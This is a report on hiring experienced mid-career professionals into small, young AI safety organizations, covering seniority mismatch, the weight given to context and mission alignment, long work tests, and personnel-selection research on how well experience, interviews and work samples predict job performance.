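# Experienced hires in young AI safety organizations: seniority mismatch and cultural friction

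## Why experienced people meet young organizations in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, whether by pursuing goals their makers never intended or by helping people who mean harm. Organizations in the field include research nonprofits, policy institutes, university groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and safety teams inside the companies that build the most capable models. Most are small, and most started within the last few years. Many began with a handful of young researchers. As they grow, they need people who have run a finance department, managed forty colleagues or dealt with a government ministry, and those people have usually spent their careers outside AI safety.

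In this report, an *experienced hire* is someone who joins after roughly ten or more years of work in another field. *Seniority mismatch* is a gap between a person's age or experience and the rank, treatment or manager that comes with the new job. For example, a 48-year-old former department head might report to a 29-year-old first-time manager.

### Small, new and growing

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the fullest public count of the AI safety workforce. Its author searched for organizations, looked at their websites and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time jobs make one). The total was about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

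The technical list has 70 entries, with a median size of five people. Fifty-five have ten or fewer people, and 45 started in 2022 or later. More than a dozen are individual professors' research groups, and one is a student team at Harvard.

These are rough numbers. One organization appears twice, and some entries are safety teams inside much larger employers. The total also covers only people at organizations that present themselves as doing AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar work under another label. A researcher at one listed center put its technical staff at about 18, while the list had ten. A member of another institute said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. So 1,100 is probably right only as an order of magnitude. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material on hiring in the field, looked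 for a reliable headcount for 2026 and did not find one.

The AI safety field is growing. Coefficient Giving, its largest philanthropic funder, made $40 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. One AI safety nonprofit plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. At that size, an organization can't settle most things in conversation, as a team of five can. It needs managers, budgets and a way to hire people the founders have never met, and a founder in a first or second job may never have seen those things done well.

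### Where the staff came from

Many of these organizations grew out of effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, and others out of academic research. Both bring people in early. Student groups at universities introduce undergraduates to the subject, and the keener ones go on to a fellowship, typically a few months of research under a mentor. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That is about twice the whole 2025 headcount, arriving in a single year. (Not all of them will be new workers: some people do several fellowships and some leave the field.)

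MATS, one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, shows how early people enter the field. Among the alumni in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

Some of the people who came in this way now hold leadership roles. 80,000 Hours reports that many organizations couldn't find seasoned professionals who understood their outlook, so they trained their early-career staff and promoted them into senior positions. Zurek believes that a significant share of the nonprofits' leaders are or used to be researchers, though she has no statistics. If she is right, an experienced hire will often report to someone who learned management on the job.

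University recruitment is probably only part of the reason EA is so young. When Bar (2025) asked about the movement's age in *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, David Moss, who works on EA's regular survey, replied that student outreach accounts for only a small minority of recruits. Most people first hear of EA through channels that are open at any age. Other replies pointed to family commitments, the pay cut, and the discomfort of joining a room full of people twenty years younger. These obstacles would keep the movement young even if it tried to recruit older people.

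### How young is young?

No survey of staff ages across AI safety organizations seems to exist. What there is instead is a set of proxies.

The closest data on the age of people in AI safety come from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which recruited about 125 alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) through a post on the forum LessWrong. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. But the respondents volunteered, the data are more than two years old, and the sample leaves out the operations, policy and communications staff whom an experienced hire is most likely to join.

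EA's own survey is larger but less directly about AI safety staff. The 2024 round had 2,078 respondents, with a mean age of 32.4 and a median of 31, up from 25 in 2014. Respondents include students, donors and people in unrelated jobs, so the figures describe a movement that AI safety recruits from, not the staff of any organization. Conference ages have a similar problem. Bar guessed from walking the halls that people at EA's Bay Area conference in February 2025 averaged about 25. Feedback forms gave a mean of 30 and a median of 29, but only for the attendees who filled one in.

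All three proxies are near 30, so a 45-year-old newcomer will probably be older than most colleagues, though perhaps by less than it first appears. None of the proxies measures how often an older person works for a younger one.

### The demand for senior people

Employers in the field say fairly consistently that they are short of senior staff. They don't all mean the same thing by it.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so money alone does not let a team grow. Organizations with this shortage hire people who need little supervision, and they become very afraid of hiring mistakes, because a hire who struggles takes up the senior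 researchers' time. They therefore rely on the evidence they trust most, which is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a known colleague who has. Teichman describes his account as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and the governance side rests on fewer conversations. The mechanism makes sense, though, and it puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A hospital administrator with twenty years' experience doesn't relieve a shortage of research supervisors, and has nobody inside the field to vouch for them.

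The other demand is for people who can run an organization. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one of its own and one by a grantmaker it does not name. In both, employers had the hardest time filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, head of operations, and senior program or people manager. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) probably reports the 80,000 Hours survey, for which Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running organizations in the field.

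The field calls most of these *generalist roles*, which include operations, management, communications and program work, much of which other fields treat as specialized. Job advertisements are consistent with the surveys. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of the 80,000 Hours job board, found that leadership roles most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research and technical skills mattered little for them.

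Both kinds of demand apply to research managers, who plan projects and keep researchers on track without necessarily doing research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do this job very well, and that anyone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading organization. However, 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into this kind of work. Its surveys also record what employers say they want, and an employer can sincerely want senior people in general but still reject each one who applies.

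New programs for senior people have begun to appear. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two additions from that autumn: a paid residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both are for technical specialists, so they do little for someone who wants to be a chief of staff.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

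Despite this demand, experienced applicants are not hired as quickly as one would expect. Organizations receive hundreds of applications for a single generalist role (670 for a special projects position in one 2026 case), yet some of these roles stay open for months.

The usual explanation is that applicants lack the right combination of experience, context and mission alignment. Zurek reports, from anecdote, that almost none of the hundreds of applicants meet the organization's expectations, and describes the market for senior operations posts as a choice between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors." *Context* is knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organizations, people and debates. *Mission alignment* is caring about the organization's goal and accepting its basic view of the risk from AI, and is unrelated to the technical alignment of AI systems. A person can easily have one without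 the other. For example, someone who left a good job out of worry about AI may not have heard of many organizations in the field. 80,000 Hours says that experienced applicants who fail early have often shown too little context, and that the rejections they receive are usually too vague for them to learn this. People disagree about how much context a senior role needs.

Some employers report stronger applicants. One hiring manager, interviewed in 2026, routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who looked qualified to go straight to the next stage. That is hard to reconcile with "almost none" unless the two accounts refer to different points in the hiring process. Candidates who look strong on paper may fail later, at the *work test* (a graded task, often timed and sometimes paid, that imitates part of the job) or the *work trial* (a period of days or weeks working with the team before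 a hiring decision). One organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in its trials.

Employers' caution is another possible explanation, and it fits what Teichman heard about the consequences of mistakes. Several applicants described organizations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire. An employer like that can have plenty of good applicants and still hire nobody. From outside, this looks the same as a shortage of talent. A count of how many people dropped out at each stage and why, even from a single employer, would distinguish the two.

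Not every organization has this problem. The leader of one small, established research group said that hiring for operations was not among its main worries, because a personal referral had filled the last gap. Where referrals work that well, the shortage is hard to see, and outsiders have little chance of hearing about the job.

### Who the first-hand accounts come from

Several of these details come from two interview studies published in 2026 by a project on generalist hiring. Its two founders were themselves changing careers into AI safety, at their own expense. One had built up operations in architecture and IT consulting firms, and the other had led technology teams and taught computer science.

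For the first study, they wrote to about 20 organizations, and twelve replied. Before publishing, they completed seven interviews and received one written reply. One of the seven was a second interview with an earlier participant, so the "eight interviews" in their summary cover at most seven people. These were senior staff who led operations, finance, hiring or whole teams, mostly in governance and field-building (the work of bringing people and money into AI safety). Few worked at technical research organizations.

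The authors are candid about their biases. They had run into the gap they were investigating, which made them likely to find it, and they began with a remedy in mind, a fellowship for specific kinds of generalist work. They also noted that people with a hiring problem have more to say about hiring than people without one, and that they stopped when they ran out of time, well before the answers began to repeat. They call their findings directional, which seems fair.

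The second study added 25 interviews, mostly with applicants. According to its description of its method, 18 interviewees were professionals trying to enter the field and seven were leaders of organizations or people who work on recruitment. Its opening line, however, refers to 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, and the article doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because seven of the professionals said they had reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable, which is more than half of 13 but well under half of 18.

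A bigger limit is that most of the applicants came through the first article, which had called the route into these jobs unreliable and asked for readers' stories. Someone who had applied once, got the job and settled in happily had little reason to write. The second study also pools people who had already made the move with people still trying, so readers can't tell which group made which complaints about hiring. Neither study was designed to follow experienced hires through their first year in the job, when a younger manager and an unfamiliar culture would matter most.

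## Deciding what a senior role requires and how much experience should count

Before an organization advertises a senior post, it has to decide how much weight to give professional skill, context and mission alignment, since few applicants are strong in all three. In the 2026 interview studies, some hiring managers put mission alignment first because they thought a committed person could learn the context later. Others put professional skill first because they thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects had already shown commitment. The same applicant's chances could therefore vary widely between employers.

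### The case for context

Forum discussions of this question often return to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, a post by Gergő Gáspár, writing as gergo (2025). Gáspár tries to explain a pattern he heard about from dozens of professionals at EA conferences. They take an introductory course, decide to change careers and apply for very selective jobs, but are rejected early without being told why, even for roles below their level. He thinks many of them have the skills but either lack context or fail to show that they have it.

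One of these professionals applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving) and failed in the first round. Shortly afterwards they went to an EA conference and told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." This is thin evidence, since he doesn't say what they had understood or whether a later application went better.

He draws the argument as a graph, with skill on the vertical axis and context on the horizontal. The nearer someone is to the top right corner, the better their chances of getting a job and doing a lot of good in it. A newcomer with twenty years in management would start near the top left, and a recent graduate who has spent three years in AI safety groups near the bottom right.

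The graph shows context as a single quantity, but gergo includes very different things in it: knowing what the organizations do and why, understanding certain ideas, reading certain books, volunteering, and meeting people at conferences. Knowing how an organization expects its work to reduce risk is plausibly useful to a chief operating officer. Volunteering and going to conferences are better evidence of commitment, or of having the time and money to do so.

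He thinks context matters less in operations, marketing and communications, specialties such as information security, and experimental technical research. He thinks it matters more in field-building, big-picture strategy, theoretical research, fundraising from the field's own donors, and middle and upper management. A head of operations belongs on both lists because the job combines operations and management, and it is one of the posts that organizations say they can't fill.

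80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior operations and strategy staff who already know the field:

- **Judgment calls.** Many decisions in a growing organization depend on why it exists. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget, hire and take risks differently from an ordinary charity, and in a small team a senior manager may have to stand in for the leadership.
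- **Culture.** People do better work, and enjoy it more, when they believe in the mission.
- **Training time.** Staff who are already stretched hesitate to spend time teaching a newcomer.

I these reasons are right, they still don't all support the same requirement.

The point about culture concerns mission alignment, which a person can have after reading two books. The point about training concerns the employer's costs, and its strength depends on how long the training takes. Only the point about judgment calls implies that someone without context would do the job badly, and it applies mostly to people who make such calls. 80,000 Hours accepts that the bar is usually lower for well-scoped posts, such as building HR or IT systems. The bar also varies between employers. MIRI, a research institute, has a detailed view of AI risk that affects all its work, while CSET, a policy center at Georgetown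 University, has less of a shared institutional view.

Some employers want applicants to understand the ideas but don't require the jargon. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group and has deliberately looked beyond insiders, replied to gergo that applicants needn't know the field's people, events or vocabulary. He does want them to have thought seriously about AI risk and to accept that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. He expects them to understand the idea of very fast AI development, for example, but not to know the phrase "takeoff speed." He warned that he might be in a minority.

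Employers can also mistake context for commitment. The distinction came up in replies to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), a freelance web designer's account of trying to enter the field. One commenter, who worked in public affairs outside AI, understood their employer's product, the reasons for building it and everyone involved, but thought the product wasn't very good and would probably leave for a better offer. A hiring manager who used context as a measure of commitment would overrate this person and underrate a worried outsider who has only just started reading.

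For senior posts, gergo also expects hiring managers to prefer a less experienced person who knows the field to an older professional with whom they might have to argue about which risks matter most. He expects managers to assume that older people change their minds less easily, and he thinks this is probably true on average. He offers no evidence for it, and an average is a poor guide to someone who has just left a career because an argument changed their mind.

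Geoffrey Miller replied that he had often met bias against older people in EA. Patrick Gruban said he had not. Gruban had just turned 50 and works at Successif, which helps mid-career and senior people move into AI risk work. He had to learn how the community communicates, but found this much like any change of field. These are only two people's experiences, and Gruban's comes from someone who succeeded in entering the field.

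### Weeks or years?

After reading the 80,000 Hours guide, one EA Forum contributor argued the opposite. In the contributor's view, senior management is a skill in itself that includes delivering on time and within budget, coaching a team, and finding and removing the obstacle that will stop a project. Companies often recruit managers into industries they barely know, and the managers learn on the job. Senior managers expect recruiters to approach them and rarely have free evenings for a reading list. The contributor therefore suggested that an organization really short of managers should check that candidates care about the mission, hire them, and give them working time to catch up. The contributor admitted that this would be unfair to people who had spent years preparing for these jobs.

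That argument relies on managers the contributor had known elsewhere, but the first of the 2026 interview studies includes a case from AI safety. One organization hired a senior professional with no experience of the field to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough in weeks and, by the organization's account, greatly improved its efficiency. Several participants said that a competent senior professional can normally learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. If so, an employer who prefers a well-read junior gains knowledge that a senior hire could soon learn, but gives up judgment that the junior would need years to develop. However, these were several of at most seven participants, and one good hire doesn't show how many similar hires went badly.

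Chris Leong, who used to run AI Safety ANZ, a small group in Australia and New Zealand, thought weeks would be enough only with a lot of individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provides, or with teaching materials that don't yet exist. He suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards. He worried more about strategy, because people in AI safety have very different views of the world, and a newcomer can reduce each view to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they have understood it, as Leong had done himself.

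Leong also pointed out that problems can appear later if an organization hires someone with little grasp of strategy and limits how far they can be promoted. An accountant might be happy with that limit, but in other jobs it could make for an awkward relationship. The person might also move to another AI safety employer, in a broader job that suits them less. Leong noted that he had little management experience himself; at its largest, his group had two part-time staff, a part-time contractor and an intern.

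Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, gave gergo an example that supports Leong's view. Someone from quantitative finance or venture capital might have excellent skills for grantmaking, but they would need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches to AI safety and who else was funding them. Learning that can take much longer than learning the main concepts.

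I think the two sides mostly have different jobs in mind.

Someone who deals with outside institutions has to describe the organization accurately and know when to bring in a colleague, and could plausibly learn enough context for that in weeks. A grantmaker has to decide which of two research programs to fund, which seems likely to take much longer to learn. Research management is harder to judge, and participants in the interview study disagreed about it. One thought that a strong project manager without research context would struggle, while another thought that context takes weeks to learn and seniority matters more. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to learn the context for any of these roles.

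An applicant who has learned little about the field from outside may learn quickly once hired, because employees hear the field's arguments every day and can ask colleagues questions. Outsiders can find it hard to get this kind of context. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist who had spent 5 to 15 hours a week on his career change for two years, told gergo that lack of context had held him back mainly at the start. The advisers and conferences that could have supplied it expected him to have a good deal already.

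### How employers read outside credentials

An organization that decides to value professional skill may still fail to recognize it in applicants. *Organizations prioritising neat signals of EA alignment might systematically miss good candidates*, an older post about EA organizations in general, is a first-person account by a structural engineer and project manager with 18 years of experience who had followed EA for about four years. The engineer sent six applications for junior operations roles and received one reply, a rejection before the interview stage. The engineer had no forum posts, no EA course on the résumé and no contacts in common with the people hiring.

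After the author acquired some of these signals, later applications got a much better response. The author's 18 years of engineering experience had not changed in the meantime, which makes this account more informative than most complaints about hiring. Still, six applications is a small sample, and the later ones may have been better written or sent to different employers. An employer hiring for operations replied that asking applicants directly about EA works better than searching their résumés for signs of it, since even very involved people often leave them out. Some of that employer's roles required no EA alignment.

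Credentials from outside the field cause similar trouble, and three organizations in the second interview study said they had difficulty judging them. A manager who has only worked in AI safety may not know what a deputy director in a ministry does, or how hard it is to become one. An applicant with about fifteen years in senior digital product jobs said that organizations couldn't find any way to use those skills. However, the employer-side participant with the most hiring experience valued some outside experience, and said the best sign in an operations candidate was earlier work at a nonprofit, with its compliance duties and funding cycles.

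People reviewing applications sometimes confidently misread a credential. One person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound for the work. In that person's experience, public health often means acting on an entirely new problem with too little information and money. They heard the criticism in general conversations and about particular projects, not as the stated reason for a rejection, so it isn't clear how often it keeps someone from being hired. An interviewer could test for rigidity by asking the candidate to describe a decision they made when no rule applied.

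A good match can also be hard to recognize from the job listing. Five people in the second interview study described listings that combined several distinct jobs under one title, seemingly made up of whatever work the organization had left undone. A specialist with twenty years in one of those jobs may look weaker than a junior who has done a little of each. Mark Aiken, replying to Marais, had seen chief of staff roles that were strategic in some organizations and close to an administrative assistant's job in others. He has done recruitment, performance management and HR policy, so he would apply for an "HR manager" role at a growing organization, but he would know not to apply if the listing asked for an "HR specialist" to set pay and handle compliance in several countries.

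Even the word "senior" is ambiguous. In the same discussion Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wrote that in many fields it is a synonym for "old," so it puts off talented young people and attracts "untalented old people." He wanted a word that meant more skilled without implying more years. Brittany Miller objected that his comment hinted at ageism, and mentioned an online session on generalist careers where many questioners believed they had experienced it. West answered that he was not reluctant to hire older people, and that he ticks the box for 20 or more years' experience on conference forms.

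He hadn't found one. He thought "apply if you can do X" mostly tests self-confidence, and "apply if you have done X" excludes people who could do it but haven't had the chance. Asking trusted contacts for names avoids the wording problem, but it means hiring from his own circle.

### What years of experience predict

Research from other workplaces supports West's distinction between skill and years. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 samples of workers to see whether experience gained before joining an organization predicted how people did there. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

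| Outcome | Correlation with pre-hire experience | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .06 | 44 | 11,785 |
| Performance in training | .11 | 21 | 8,176 |
| Turnover | .00 | 32 | 11,676 |

A correlation of .06 accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in performance. Experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations was barely more predictive, at .07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better at the very start of a new job, though few studies had looked at this.

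These figures cover only people whom an employer had already hired. Among them, extra years of experience did little to predict who would do well, but that doesn't show that a person who has never managed anyone could run an organization of 40. *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, a university news article by Heller, quotes Van Iddekinge's advice: "Don't ignore experience," but find better ways to measure it. The finding soon reached the EA Forum through *Experience Doesn't Predict a New Hire's Success* (2019), which reported its author's impression that some EA organizations already gave experience less weight than most firms do.

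Instead of counting years of experience, employers could use measures that correlate more strongly with job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations of .42 for structured interviews, .40 for tests of job knowledge, .33 for work samples and .07 for years of experience. An influential 1998 review gave .18 for experience, but the two estimates may draw on many of the same studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The gap between .40 and .07 suggests that years of experience are a poor proxy for the knowledge they are supposed to produce. It also gives some support to employers who test candidates' knowledge of AI safety, provided that the job uses that knowledge. A finance director, for example, doesn't need to know the field's history.

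*Unpacking Prior Experience* (Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard, 2008) offers an explanation for the weak link. It draws on the work histories of 771 applicants to a large American insurer's call centers, 197 of whom the company hired. Supervisors and HR managers rated each employee's knowledge and skill, and a separate annual review rated performance on a six-point scale. People with more experience in the same occupation tended to know more, and people who knew more performed much better. But among employees with equal knowledge, those with more experience performed slightly worse.

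The two effects nearly cancel. By the study's coefficients, an employee with ten times as many months of experience as a colleague would score about 0.12 points higher because of greater knowledge and about 0.14 points lower because of the other effects of that experience.

Dokko and colleagues think that the "whatever else" is mostly habit. Many insurers haggle with customers over claims. The insurer in their study charged more and competed on service, so an adjuster who kept haggling would do badly. A manager there described an adjuster who had come from another insurer. When a customer complained about a late appraiser, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number, but the manager thought he should have called the appraiser himself.

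Some other results fit this explanation. The penalty was smaller for employees whose supervisors rated them as adaptable, and for those who felt they fitted the company's culture. Experience in other occupations carried no penalty. The adaptability result is weaker than it looks, because supervisors also drafted the performance reviews and could have rated employees they liked highly on both. The researchers expected the penalty to shrink the longer people stayed at the company, but found no evidence that it did.

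An experienced hire in AI safety often changes industry but keeps the same occupation, as when a hospital's finance director becomes a nonprofit's finance director. At the insurer, both the knowledge and the penalty came from experience in the occupation, so such a hire might bring some of each. But the insurer's employees averaged only about two years in their occupation before joining, and answering claims calls is very different from running a department.

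Studies of leaders are more relevant to senior hires, and they also find that experience can hurt. Hamori and Koyuncu (2015), in *Experience Matters?*, studied chief executives of the largest American companies. *The CEO Experience Trap*, their summary for managers, reports a sample of 501, about 20% of whom had been a chief executive before. Companies led by repeat chief executives had lower returns on assets over the three years after the appointment. The link was strongest for those who came straight from their previous chief executive job, or from a company of similar size or in a related industry. Struggling companies may be more likely to pick an experienced chief executive, which would produce the same pattern. Hamori and Koyuncu controlled for earlier company performance and for whether the person came from outside, but this kind of study can't rule out every difference between the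 companies.

Desai (2022), in *Experience as a Double-Edged Sword*, analyzed 404 team-seasons in the English Premier League between 1996 and 2019 and found that football managers with no previous experience and those with a great deal both did better than those in between. The pattern was stronger for managers who had spent more of their careers in the Premier League. Desai's explanation is that moderate experience makes people confident in their methods before they have mastered the job. However, the novices were often team captains or members of a previous manager's staff, so clubs had seen a lot of them before appointing them.

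None of this research comes from AI safety organizations, and the effects at the insurer were small. The research gives little reason to require a fixed number of years of experience or to assume that the most similar previous job is the best preparation. 80,000 Hours suggests that a top candidate might have led operations while an organization grew from a handful of people to 30 or more. That person probably has the most useful knowledge and may also have the firmest views on how to use it.

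### Splitting a head of operations post

Suppose a research nonprofit of 25 people expects to double within a year and wants its first head of operations. The work covers finance, HR, recruitment, events, IT and communications. The founders' draft listing asks for ten years' experience, a startup background and deep familiarity with AI safety. Almost nobody fits this description, and the listing doesn't show which requirements matter.

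The founders could instead go through the decisions that the new person will make alone, and ask when each piece of knowledge becomes necessary. The result might look like this:

| | Needed on day one | Can learn in three months | Never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional skill** | Managing people; running a budget; building a hiring process; noticing when the accountant has made a mistake | The organization's software; its funders' reporting rules | Doing the payroll personally; a startup background |
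| **Context** | What the organization does, and why its staff think advanced AI could be catastrophic | The main funders and partner organizations; what the researchers need; how staff views on the pace of AI affect the budget | Judging which research direction is most promising; knowing the history of forum debates |
| **Mission alignment** | Caring about the goal, and taking the risk seriously | | Belonging to EA; sharing the founders' forecasts |

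Before the interview, a serious applicant can learn the context needed on day one. Payroll is in the last column because, according to 80,000 Hours, even small organizations almost always give it to other staff or outside consultants. Communications was removed because it is a different profession. The space under mission alignment is empty because an organization can't count on teaching someone to care by a deadline.

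Which column a requirement belongs in depends on what the founders want. If the head of operations must stand in for the chief executive from the first week, knowledge of funders and strategy is required on day one, which rules out most outsiders. If the chief executive can share those decisions for three months, those outsiders remain eligible. Leong's point about promotion also applies, so founders who hope that this person will become chief operating officer should look for someone who enjoys arguing about strategy, even if they don't yet know much about it.

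The insurer study suggests adding a list of habits that might cause trouble. A hospital administrator may be used to getting three signatures for every purchase, which would badly slow a team of 25. But the founders may be approving large payments by chat message, and the administrator would be right to stop that. It helps to work out before the interviews which of the organization's unusual practices are deliberate and which are problems nobody has fixed.

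Some of the work may not need a permanent employee. In his replies to Marais, Aiken suggested short contracts for jobs such as streamlining recruitment or reviewing legal templates, which would also let both sides test the fit. Another forum user told gergo that she connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organizations working on policy, and recommended hiring such specialists for single projects, which they can do without joining the community.

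## Work tests, interviews and other hiring steps for experienced candidates

An application to an AI safety organization usually begins with a form and a résumé. Candidates who pass that stage often do a timed work test, sometimes two, and then a series of interviews. The last few may do a work trial lasting a day to a week. A friend told gergo that one established organization flew its two finalists to the office to work alongside the staff for a week.

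Most of the evidence on how experienced people fare in this process comes from the second of the 2026 interview studies, which is based mainly on conversations with applicants. The longest process in the study had eight stages and took eight months. The candidate, a senior professional applying to manage a small team, did two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The candidate said that hiring for a higher-level job in another industry would have involved less.

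### Where the steps misfit senior people

Problems can start with the application form. One applicant found forms that had several essay questions but were supposed to take half an hour, and five interviewees said that employers' time estimates were often much too low. A reviewer may then spend anywhere from 30 seconds to five minutes on each application. Thirty seconds is enough for a recent graduate's résumé, but too short to assess twenty years of work at employers the reviewer has never heard of.

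Some people expect to skip the form. Patrick Gruban of Successif wrote in reply to Bar that experienced professionals sometimes complain when an organization invites them to a job and then makes them start at the first stage. The two sides probably understand the invitation differently. A recruiter may mean only that the person should apply, while someone used to headhunters takes it to mean that the organization has already looked at their record and wants a serious conversation. Gruban had never applied for a job until his late forties, because work had always come through people he knew.

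In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), an online question session, a corporate employee with 15 years' experience said a job had looked exciting until he saw that it required a seven-hour work test. The test was paid, but he already had a full-time job and cared more about the time, which he estimated at two free evenings or a whole weekend day. He had done about four work tests before, approved of them in general, and thought four hours was more typical.

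The length of a work test is easier to fix than its content. One candidate in the interview study took a test focused on one skill for a role whose description centered on another. The first of the two studies, *AI safety is maturing*, also reports early doubts about whether the tests measure the skills that the jobs need. Measuring those skills is hard for senior roles, even for a careful employer. A three-hour exercise can show whether someone writes a sensible hiring plan, but not much about how they would handle two colleagues who have stopped speaking to each other.

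Interviews could fill that gap, but only if the interviewer can judge the answers. In eight accounts in the second study, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning to assess professions such as operations and communications. Some of the interviewers were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on AI-generated questions. An interviewer who has never run a budget can look up a good question about budgeting but will struggle to tell whether a fluent answer is also a good one. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests and then found that the final interviewer was unfamiliar with their earlier submission.

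Multi-day, in-person work trials can be hard to attend because of travel, visas and time away from a current job. A graduate between two fellowships can usually go, but a department head with school-age children may have to use up a week of holiday and explain it to an employer who doesn't know they are looking for another job.

The hours these steps take are harder to find for someone with a demanding job and a family, though none of the steps began as a way to keep out older people. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a much-read account from 2019, is by a recent medical graduate who applied for 20 positions in a year and got no offer. The applications took about 300 hours, including 32 for a chief of staff application that ended with a two-day trial, and employers paid for some of the time in only four of the 20 cases. Applying for fellowships for newcomers can also take many hours.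 In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one successful applicant logged 17.5 hours for the Astra fellowship, of which the interview took half an hour.

Employers may not hear about much of this. One interviewee holds back feedback from an organization if it also acts as a reference and is in close contact with other organizations where the interviewee may apply later.

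### Why employers want tests

The organization with 670 applications for one special projects post would need about 56 hours to spend five minutes on each, or 335 hours to hold a half-hour call with every applicant. Reading applications also doesn't narrow the field enough. Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in the *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* that for most jobs he manages, more than 100 applicants look plausibly qualified at that stage. A test that takes the employer ten minutes to mark is an obvious next step, even if it takes each candidate three hours.

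AI has made the written application less useful as well. Participants in *AI safety is maturing* said that people can now apply so easily that an application no longer shows real interest, and that polished answers no longer show whether someone thinks clearly. The second study found résumés that matched the job description too exactly to be authentic. One recruiter had calls with applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their résumés.

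An accurate résumé can still be misleading. At one organization, people with impressive operations résumés did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgment. The study doesn't give the number of candidates, and an experienced person may do badly in a trial because the tools and habits are new to them. Still, the result is a good reason to see candidates work before hiring them. Work tests also help applicants from outside the field, who can show skills that nobody in it can vouch for.

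Recruiters in the AMA, who worked mostly for EA organizations rather than AI safety ones, defended long tests on similar grounds. Evan Vandermeer of Open Philanthropy thought two hours might be enough for some roles, while tests for others might keep yielding useful information for seven or eight. He said hiring managers there found the longer tests very valuable and would otherwise have dropped them. He accepted that long tests might put off some strong candidates, and agreed that employers should keep asking whether a test could be shorter.

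His colleague Phil Zealley said that candidates complained mainly about the length of the process and the lack of feedback, and that Open Philanthropy had begun to use one work test instead of two where it could. He also said it was really hard to find out whether people had decided not to apply because of what they had heard about the process, and Richards said the same about GiveWell. This weakens the defense, because hiring managers see the useful things a long test reveals but not the people who decided against applying when they read that it would take seven hours.

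*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to expect an established person to quit a job for a three-month fellowship with no guarantee of work afterwards. One commenter replied that such obstacles may be good because they select for people who are really committed. The commenter conceded that family duties can stop even very committed people, but still thought that people undervalue such filters.

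Some filtering for commitment seems reasonable in a field where pay is often lower and jobs less secure, but hours of unpaid or lightly paid work are a poor filter because they select for people with free time and no better offer. A candidate who has just left a stable, well-paid job because they were worried about AI, as at least three people in the second study had, has already given stronger evidence of commitment than an eight-hour test could.

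### How well tests and interviews predict performance

The man put off by the seven-hour test cited a book by 80,000 Hours that gives correlations with job performance of .54 for work samples and .51 for structured interviews. He asked why employers put so much more effort into tests when the two figures were so close.

His figures come from the influential 1998 review and are out of date. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and ranked structured interviews first. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers against a guide they agreed on beforehand.

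| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The last column allows for differences between workplaces. In about nine settings out of ten, the method should do better than the figure shown.

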